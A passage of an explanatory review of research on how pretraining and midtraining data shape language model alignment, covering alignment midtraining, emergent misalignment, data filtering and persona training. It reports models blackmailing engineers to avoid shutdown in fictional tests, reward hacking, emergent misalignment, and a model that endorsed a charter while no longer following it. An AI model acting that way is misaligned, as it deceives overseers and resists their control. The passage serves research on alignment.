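A model could learn to pick the described answer without acquiring a disposition, meaning a tendency to act that way in situations unlike those in the training documents. The article questions can't test for a disposition, because each describes nearly the same scenario as thousands of training documents.

The textbook questions are a better test, and the alignment documents lowered the rate there by 34 points. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on many of the same themes. The right answer is also easy to recognise. When Tice and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to choose as a misaligned AI would, it picked the misaligned option 99% of the time. A model could do well on both sets by learning that an AI picks the option that keeps its developers informed and in control. That would be a useful generalisation, but we don't know whether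 it would hold when the options aren't written out.

Two other results suggest that the effect was fairly narrow. The base models barely differed on the Big Five personality traits (such as extraversion and agreeableness). And when Tice and colleagues replaced the scenario documents with fiction, the benefit mostly disappeared. One set of 881 million tokens, which put a kind and steadfast AI into public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, did much worse than the scenario documents. This may be because most of the text in the stories is plot and scenery, or because the scenario documents resemble the test. A 6.9-billion-parameter model may also be too small to apply what it learns from a loyal character in a novel to a decision about its successor's training.

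The size of the models limits the other findings too. The models couldn't carry out long tasks with tools, so Tice and colleagues had to measure which of two sentences the models chose. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Leading developers now use this training heavily, and it could weaken whatever the documents taught.

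In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does separately from what it says. Their model plays a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, choosing crews by qualification and by who has had the fewest runs, or it can choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. After some ordinary instruction training, they showed it 8,192 sample decisions in which the correct crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

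When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A version trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks chose profit 92% of the time. The documents determined which motive the model learned from identical, ambiguous examples, which strongly supports the general idea behind Turner's hypothesis.

Then Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the sample decisions, or 2%, so that the clerk chose profit over the charter. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it for its principles would not have revealed the change. The setting is artificial and most conditions had a single training run, but the result is a good reason not to treat a low misalignment score on written scenarios as a prediction of how a model will act.

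Two of the charter's clauses never came up in the sample decisions. The documents raised compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53%, but Baines and colleagues found that the gain shrank when they replaced worked examples in the documents with general descriptions. The documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment are mostly worked examples, in which an AI faces a dilemma and chooses what to do, so essays that speculate about AI in general may have less influence.

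### Tests by AI companies

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) directly followed up Tice and colleagues' work. As Baines and colleagues summarise the results, the effects of training on documents about AI tended to disappear during post-training for reasoning, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic conversations and tasks with tools. In most settings, documents about misaligned AI helped as much as documents about aligned AI. This resembles the surprising result in Tice and colleagues' post-trained models and suggests that some of the benefit comes from making the subject familiar, however the AI in the documents behaves.

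Anthropic's results are more favourable. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits tests in which models faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In a shorter version of the paper, Anthropic attributes Claude 4's behaviour largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of tool use. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its safety training on a smaller model, the rate of misaligned actions fell only slightly. This is consistent with the tendency existing before post-training, but doesn't show that writing about AI caused it.

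Anthropic then trained on stories about an aligned AI and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Claude is meant to have. This reduced the misaligned actions to less than a third of their previous level. Fiction seems to have worked better here than it did for Tice and colleagues, but Anthropic combined the stories with documents that explained the principles, and its models were presumably much larger.

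Related Anthropic research on "model spec midtraining" averages over four training runs with different random seeds, an advantage over Tice and colleagues' experiment. Training on documents that explain the intended behaviour, then fine-tuning on examples of it, worked better than fine-tuning on the examples alone at every amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 samples. This evidence suggests that documents help most when later training teaches the same behaviour.

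### Villains who aren't machines

A model can also become misaligned through training that never mentions AI. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to recommend enslaving humanity in answer to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. On the persona account, this works like the archaic bird names, because insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious speaker.

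Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none did consistently better than the others, so documents about good AI may not have given a model a robust character. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model trained on those documents recommended "absolute censorship". The fine-tuned models also made more misaligned choices in the two-option scenarios, which is some evidence that those questions don't only measure how well a model remembers the documents.

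*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that a more specific remedy failed in a similar way. Models that learn reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked) often become misaligned in other ways. Prompting the model during training with a statement that the hacking is acceptable largely prevents this. The researchers tried to get the same effect by training on synthetic documents arguing that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model came to express that belief, even in debate and under hostile prompting, but the documents didn't protect it from the wider misalignment.

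In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where the malicious speakers come from by looking for them inside four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of open-ended questions, while those trained on good advice almost never did.

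They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared each feature's average activation in the two copies. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and requests to bypass a model's restrictions were more active in the harmful copy than in the good one, while features for refusal and for being an assistant were less active.

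To test whether these features caused the behaviour, Vetter and colleagues switched them on in the well-behaved copies. They replaced the model's internal state h at some layer with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. About a fifth of the features they selected produced misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature that responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" produced misalignment in 62% of answers, more than the harmful fine-tuning had. Turning a feature down, or strengthening one that the fine-tuning had suppressed, could bring a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers close to 1%.

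Finally, they ran one million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each harmful feature. The top documents included fan pages about villains, stories of domination, first-person accounts of abuse and mocking political blogs. None of these themes requires an AI, and a pre-1900 corpus would also contain plenty of villains. A filter for writing about AI would leave most such material in place, which might be why filtering didn't protect Tice and colleagues' model from emergent misalignment.

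Strong activation doesn't prove that a document taught the model the feature. The developers of these models haven't released their training data, so Vetter and colleagues searched part of the Olmo 3 corpus instead. They couldn't afford to remove the documents and pretrain again, so they fine-tuned models on those documents. The human-written text didn't reliably cause misalignment, even after they cleaned it and paired it with matching questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that answered incoherently 32% of the time.

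Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent, when it was fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same documents as inspiration. Question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini based on random web pages produced only 4.0% under the same settings, so the villainous content mattered. But the effect also depended on either the form of an assistant's reply or something about model-written prose, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link the assistant role to a persona the model already has. If so, human-written stories could still supply that persona during pretraining, even though fine-tuning on them does little.

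Fine-tuning may do more than make a model choose a different persona. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 different people, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same persona also became less consistent, though none of the four models tested showed a detectable loss on a general knowledge test. Costa and Vicente conclude that the training damages a model's ability to portray distinct people. Harmless training on secure code raised the share of extreme ratings to 48%, so the malicious content accounts for only part of the damage.

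The difference between human and synthetic text also affects how far Tice and colleagues' results apply to the existing web. Their largest effects came from documents that models wrote to match particular test scenarios. Only the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered corpora concerns what people have written about AI. The base models trained on those two corpora differed by 14 points on article questions, and the gap shrank to 6 after post-training.

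## Does removing harmful text make a better-behaved model?

Tice and colleagues removed a whole subject, AI, whether or not the text was harmful. Most filters target text that developers consider bad. Some developers remove toxic language, such as slurs and threats, so that the model doesn't insult people. Some remove dangerous knowledge so that it can't help anyone build a weapon. A developer might also remove examples of bad conduct, such as a conversation in which one person helps another commit fraud, in the hope of making the model more decent. A single forum post can contain all three kinds of text, but the experiments so far suggest that removing facts works much better than removing bad behaviour.

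### How filters find the text

The simplest filter is a blocklist. The original version of C4, a widely used corpus of web pages, left out every page that contained any word on a public list of obscenities. Matching words is fast, but it can't distinguish abuse from a news report about abuse.

A document classifier is a small network trained on labeled examples to give each document a score. Developers discard documents that score beyond a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text. Perspective API, which several of the studies below use to score toxicity, was trained on people's ratings of online comments.

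*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that can use both a list of key terms and a classifier to find text on hazardous biology. A language model extracted the terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further review, and the classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, could judge the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

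Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases rather than whole documents. They point out that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English web pages. A document filter could have prevented this only by discarding whole pages of English.

They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They began with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature-finding network that Vetter and colleagues used on misaligned models. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. This way the filter catches the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder over an entire corpus would have taken too much computation, so they used its labels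 to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of using the labels. The first switched off the loss on medical tokens, as Minder and colleagues did for whole documents. The second, removal, also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never read them.

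### Toxicity, quality and age

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested several common filters by pretraining 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each model on the tasks they tested it on, so any remaining differences should come from pretraining. They ran each experiment once.

Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on heavily filtered text produced less toxic language but were worse at recognising it. Their strictest toxicity filter kept 61% of C4, and average question-answering performance fell by 2.7%. Having less data may explain part of that loss. But when they removed the *least* toxic 8% of the corpus instead, question answering improved by 1.7%, and the models recognised toxicity better than any others in the study.

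*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) had already reported that correcting a model with further pretraining made it less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but that some prompts could still elicit it. We would expect this if the training made toxic speakers less likely without removing them from the model.

Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter, a classifier that gives higher scores to pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 improved question answering by 2.5%. Performance was still slightly above the baseline when the filter removed more than half of the corpus.

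The quality filter also made the models more toxic. One likely reason is that books score well on quality but contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. Leaving books out of another corpus, the Pile, reduced toxic output more than leaving out any other source. Books can't be the full explanation, because removing the *highest*-quality pages made the models more toxic too. The classifier also gave low scores to academic papers, medical articles and code, so a quality filter may discard a lot of expert writing.

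A date cutoff is also a filter. Longpre and colleagues trained four models on versions of C4 collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested them on news, Twitter and science tasks from different years. Performance fell as the number of years between the corpus and the test grew, in either direction. It fell faster when the test was newer than the corpus, but the 2022 model also did worse than older models on material from the Obama years. Fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test didn't eliminate this drop.

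On average, a year of mismatch in the pretraining data reduced performance about a seventh as much as a year of mismatch in the fine-tuning data. Pretraining mismatch had almost no effect on a model with only 20 million parameters, so larger models may be more sensitive to the age of their corpus. However, the four corpora span only nine years, and the dates record when someone collected a page, not when its author wrote it. We therefore can't multiply the yearly loss by 120 to predict the effect of a 1900 cutoff.

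### Adding toxic text on purpose

If filtering makes a model worse at recognising toxicity, it might also make the model harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They kept about 20 billion tokens of C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps from 0% to 25%. They trained each model twice with different random seeds.

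They then tried to make the models less toxic by steering, which meant turning down toxicity inside the model, much as Vetter and colleagues turned down harmful features. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a general dataset of preferred answers. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if the treatment makes the model worse at predicting language in general.

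| Corpus and treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
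| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Before steering or DPO, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After weak steering or DPO, it was less toxic than the clean model, with almost no difference in loss. Strong steering made the 4chan model look even less toxic, but also did much more damage to its language. A fairer comparison is between the clean model under strong steering and the 4chan model under medium steering, because their losses are similar. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on the other test.

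With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the added posts helped much less, lowering toxicity on ToxiGen only from 39.3 to 37.6. In another test, an automated attack searched for prompts that would make the models comply with harmful requests. It succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests against each unsteered model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference is only 15 requests, at the steering strength that did the most damage to the 4chan model's language.

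Li and colleagues think that toxic text helps because it gives the model a more distinct representation of toxicity. A network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features share directions. If toxicity shares a direction with something useful, suppressing toxicity also damages the useful feature. Li and colleagues define a feature's entanglement as the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ|, where vᵢ is that feature's direction and vⱼ is any other feature's, both with length 1. In a tiny network with 12 features in 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding data for them reduced their entanglement.

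The evidence from the language models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual parts of the network. On average, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model whose training data was 25% 4chan than in the clean model. The gain was larger for the most accurate classifiers, and steering uses the parts of the network those classifiers were trained on.

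### Removing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter, which used only the blocklist, removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

A model could beat chance on the original test without knowing the subject, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model scored each answer separately, without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects showed no noticeable decline.

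The ignorance was also hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as well as models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a harmful subject. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore any of the filtered models' missing knowledge. However, the filtered models could still answer questions when given a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool may not stay ignorant.

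Rathi and Radford also found that filtering becomes more effective in larger models. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one of them wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, which is closely related to medicine, but not in other sciences or the humanities.

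These results are good evidence that a model can't reconstruct detailed facts from the rest of its corpus, at least at this size. A 1900 cutoff should likewise keep a model from learning about later discoveries, provided the corpus excludes them. But the French in GPT-2 suggests that a little text might be enough, so a modern preface or footnote in an old book could teach the model about them.

### Rewriting and labelling

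In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared deleting harmful text with several controlled ways of keeping it in the corpus. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the corpus. Another model rewrote pages scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the dangers. In one example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Pages scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into educational articles, which they call moral education.

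All the models then received the same safety training, after which they refused nearly every harmful request. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems and tested them again to see how well the refusals lasted. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the fine-tuning. From the third row on, each corpus includes everything in the row above it.

| Pretraining corpus | Harmful requests that succeeded |
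|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| With moral education | 20.0% |
| With warning markers | about 8% |

The markers in the last row are special tokens that Maini and colleagues inserted at random points in harmful text. As the model writes, a developer can check how likely it is to produce a marker next and drop continuations where that probability is high. When Maini and colleagues introduced the markers only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

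Training on only the safest pages made the model 5 points worse, though some of that could be chance, and those pages are also much less varied than the full corpus. The improvements lower in the table are larger, but they don't come only from keeping harmful material. The refusal dialogues directly demonstrate the behaviour the test measures. Their success is similar to that of the documents about well-behaved AI in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and is better evidence about the effect of adding good examples than of keeping bad ones.

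Minder and colleagues used Maini and colleagues' classifier in a larger experiment, with models of 3 billion parameters. Their filtered model learned nothing from documents scored 3 or higher. Other versions learned from all the documents, about 10% of which also contained a short first-person reflection judging the text by a written constitution. On moral dilemmas, the filtered and unfiltered models both prioritized learning and creativity, while models that had seen reflections from the start of pretraining put truthfulness and justice first. Every version with reflections also resisted attempts to get around its safety training better than the filtered and unfiltered models did. All the models had the same post-training, but Minder and colleagues had written it to match the persona in the reflections, which probably gave the versions with reflections an advantage.

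### Why facts and conduct differ

O'Brien and colleagues speculate about why these results conflict. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that hasn't read them can't make up for the missing knowledge. Behaving badly takes no special knowledge, since a model can form an insult from ordinary words or try to help with a crime it knows little about. Filtering therefore leaves the model able to misbehave, and later training has to suppress behaviour that the model has rarely seen and may represent poorly.

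The first half of this explanation has good support. The second half is less certain, because filtering does reduce bad behaviour in a base model. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models produced less toxic text, and Li and colleagues' clean model was less toxic than the others before any attempt to correct its behaviour. The disadvantage appeared only when the researchers asked a model to recognise toxicity or tried to correct the model's behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues didn't turn their models into chat assistants, so their experiment can't show whether missing knowledge causes the same problem.

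Rathi and Radford did test this, by training their chat models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many new medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. This suggests that a model doesn't have to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only had to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text offers no such clue, because most of its words also appear in harmless text.

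In a further test that fits this account, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but had difficulty telling neurology from infectious disease. So they also had a poor representation of the material they hadn't been trained on, but this didn't matter for a blanket refusal. A developer would probably have difficulty getting such a model to discuss one part of a filtered subject and refuse another. The account doesn't explain why the model trained with document filtering, which had also been trained on much less medical text, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

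Li and colleagues' models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan posts rose to 25%, but steering worked best at 10% and then became less effective. If a clearer representation were all that mattered, steering should have kept improving. Tice and colleagues' post-trained models also fit this explanation only partly, because the filtered model still did better than the unfiltered one.

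It is also unclear whether a model needs to see harmful text itself or only descriptions of it. Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages describe harmful things without reproducing them, and adding these pages made the effects of safety training last longer. Reading about cruelty in a history book might therefore be enough, in which case a corpus of expert writing wouldn't need any 4chan posts.

A direct test would remove toxic language from one copy of a corpus and medical facts from another, train a model on each, and give both models the same post-training and tests. None of these studies did that. They used different corpora and measures, and the models in the toxicity experiments were much smaller than those O'Brien and colleagues trained. The amount of toxic text may also matter more than its share of the corpus. Li and colleagues' best results came from adding roughly 2 billion tokens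 of 4chan to a corpus that contained almost no similar text. If a filter left 0.1% toxic text in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, the model would still be trained on 2 billion toxic tokens.

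## How much of this survives post-training?

Some effects of a corpus last through post-training, while others fade quickly. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining, and these still made a difference after post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used documents about animals, which lost nearly all their advantage after the model was trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions. Most people only use a model after post-training, so a developer choosing a corpus needs to know which effects are likely to last.

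### Springing back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that post-training is fragile because the pretraining corpus is so much larger. The paper measures how well a model fits a dataset by the dataset's compression rate, its compressed length divided by its original length. The shortest code for a token with probability p is about −log₂ p bits long, which is also the token's loss, so the compression rate rises as the model gets worse at predicting the data.

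Suppose a model has learned a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a small post-training dataset D₂, and someone then fine-tunes it on a little other data. Ji and colleagues derive that the model's fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

Here Δ is the change in the distance between the model's predictions and the dataset. If the corpus is 1,000 times larger than the post-training data, the fit to the post-training data should change 1,000 times as much as the fit to the corpus. Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further.

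The derivation assumes that the model learns all the datasets together. In practice, post-training comes last, and text learned later can influence the model more than its size suggests. The figure of 1,000 therefore illustrates the idea but does not forecast what would happen in a real model.

In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes barely (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so this is indirect evidence of a pull towards pretraining.

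In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models with more training in the first stage started out better but deteriorated faster in the second and ended up worse, after which the decline levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

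However, a model that becomes negative after training on negative reviews may just be learning from the reviews. The evidence for reversion would be more convincing if neutral training brought back the old behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found some evidence of this when fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of their post-training safeguards. The amount of data isn't all that matters, since *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some fine-tuning examples cause more reversion than others.

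### A persona from the first token

If a model tends to revert to its pretraining, a developer could try training the desired character in during pretraining. Minder and colleagues did this with their first-person reflections. A Qwen model read the beginning of a web document along with a written constitution, then commented on the document in about 53 tokens, citing any relevant articles. The researchers inserted the comment at that point in the document, after a special token that marked the change of speaker. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless, so that the persona wouldn't appear only next to harmful material. The reflections added 0.55% to the training text.

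They trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and gave all five the same post-training.

| Version | When it saw reflections | Choices in risky dilemmas | Resistance to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Never | Baseline | Baseline |
| Filtered | Never | No clear gain | Baseline |
| Throughout | From the first token | Much better | Better |
| Late | Midtraining only | No gain | Better still |
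| Both | Throughout, then again in midtraining | Much better | Better still |

The late version learned from the same reflections as the version that saw them throughout, but it kept the unmodified model's ranking of values. Only the two versions that saw reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. In dilemmas where one option was risky, such as deceiving people about a drug trial, the "throughout" version beat the late one by about 19 percentage points. With smaller models (1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens), the advantage was only about 4 points.

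That growth suggests small experiments could underestimate the benefit of starting early. But the larger model also saw about five times as much text, and so about five times as many reflections, so either its size or the additional data could be responsible. The comparison covers only two scales, and Minder and colleagues caution that their results come from one random seed.

The values also survived some further changes. Varying the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% made little difference to them. When Minder and colleagues trained the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples, values weakened in every version, but the two versions with early reflections still scored higher than the others. Refusals held up much less well. In one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the version, and the early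 reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training brought that share back to about 2%.

All of this depended on post-training that matched the persona. Minder and colleagues had rewritten the assistant's answers to include reflections in the same voice. When they instead used the original answers from the same conversations, the early reflections no longer helped in the risky dilemmas. Using the same speaker token in both stages made little difference.

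On the persona account, this happens because ordinary chatbot answers don't sound like someone who reflects on a constitution, so they are better evidence for some other speaker in the corpus. The model may still be able to imitate the persona from pretraining, but nothing prompts it to when a user asks a question. The missing step is getting the model to answer users as that persona, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding.

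In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The unmodified model had never encountered that article, so it never cited it. The "throughout" model cited it about 21% as often as it did after full post-training. So once post-training has connected the Assistant to the persona, the Assistant can draw on things it learned about the persona only in pretraining, although citing an article doesn't mean following it.

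Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. This seems too strong, because they tested only one fairly light kind of post-training, supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 short conversations with no reinforcement learning.

### Early or late?

Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents by adding them at the very end. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, go further, finding that safety text has to come last to have an effect. They made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens so far. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind, such as ordinary web text, mathematics, or harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers, then gave all six the same post-training.

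After supervised fine-tuning, the copy trained on web text and the copy trained on safety text refused harmful requests about equally often, so an ordinary test at that stage would have shown little difference between them. Lu and colleagues then applied direct preference optimisation with general preference data not aimed at safety. Refusal fell by 32 points in the web-text copy and 24 points in the safety-text copy.

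To test whether the order of the data mattered, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million of filtered web text. Refusal fell by an average of 21 points across three benchmarks when the safety text came last, and by 36 when it came first, which was about as much as it fell without any safety text.

This result and Minder and colleagues' seem opposed because the two experiments compare different things. Minder and colleagues' "early" model was trained on reflections until the end of training, so they compared continuous exposure with late exposure. In Lu and colleagues' order test, the safety text stopped, and training on 500 million tokens of other text was enough to remove its effect. A model trained entirely on pre-1900 or expert text has continuous exposure, at least until someone adds another kind of text in midtraining.

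The studies still disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Lu and colleagues measured refusals, and Minder and colleagues also found that late reflections were enough for resisting attacks. Starting early did better only in Minder and colleagues' tests of values. But the difference in outcomes doesn't explain why late documents worked for Tice and colleagues, who also tested choices in dilemmas.

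The kind of text may explain that. Tice and colleagues' documents described AIs in situations much like those in the test questions, and a model may need little exposure to such text to learn answers it is soon tested on. Reflections on miscellaneous web pages have less in common with a test question about, for example, a drug trial. Still, reflections added late in training also did little to improve scores on a test of the constitution itself, which they taught directly.

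Part of the reason could be that Minder and colleagues switched off the loss on the documents surrounding the late reflections, so the model learned only from the reflections. In a small-scale experiment, reflections added from the first token also did little to improve results on the constitution test when the model didn't learn from the harmful documents around them. Switching off the loss might therefore have put the late version at a disadvantage unrelated to timing.

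Scale alone is a poor explanation. Tice and colleagues trained models more than twice as large on about the same number of tokens, so they should have seen a bigger advantage from starting early if that advantage simply grew with scale.

Developers need more late text when a model has had more pretraining. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion, the protection fell from 9 points to 3, and the results varied a lot between seeds. After 4 trillion tokens, the protection was about half a point. Their results suggest that the late text has to be at least 0.1% of what came before. For Olmo 3, which had 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, that would be 5.5 billion tokens, which would easily fit into a midtraining mix of 100 billion.

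The protection was also of limited use. The copy trained on safety text refused harmless requests more often too, and the copies' answers differed only weakly, if at all, in how harmful a classifier rated them.

### What post-training changes in everyone

Most of the evidence that a corpus's influence survives post-training comes from researchers who added something unusual to the corpus and looked for it afterwards. Comparing an ordinary base model with its assistant version shows what post-training changes, since both were pretrained on the same corpus.

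Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people decided whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The researchers gave each model the transcript and measured the probability it assigned to the participant's actual response.

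Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for training on reasoning. These gaps are small by the usual conventions, but they seem to be growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

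After post-training, models' most likely answers matched people's less often. Post-trained models also tend to be more certain of their answers, which could make them worse at predicting people's varied behaviour, but greater certainty alone would not explain the drop in matches. The gap was largest in reasoning tasks and in experiments on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that reasoning training replaces human biases with correct answers.

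Post-training can also have the opposite effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of such experiments, predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better on tasks it hadn't seen. The direction of the change depends on what developers train for, and they mostly train for correct and helpful answers.

Telling a model a participant's age, gender, nationality and education barely improved its predictions, which does not fit easily with a simple version of the persona account. Perhaps the participant's earlier answers in the transcript already gave the model better evidence than a description could.

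Post-training's effect on prose is easier to notice. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues (2025) gave models 500 words of human writing and had them write the next 500. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses (such as "leaning forward, she spoke") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations (such as "implementation" for "implement") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often. Llama base models wrote more like people than the instruction-tuned versions did.

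*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a Llama 3.1 base model matched human style best overall. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did well on one dimension of style where most other models failed. The researchers think this is partly because it had no instruction tuning and partly because it was the last model in their comparison whose corpus contained no text written by earlier models. If so, some of the familiar AI style now also comes from pretraining. Sampling settings matter too, since GPT-3.5 Turbo continued texts very well when it sampled from its probabilities but very badly when it always chose the most likely token.

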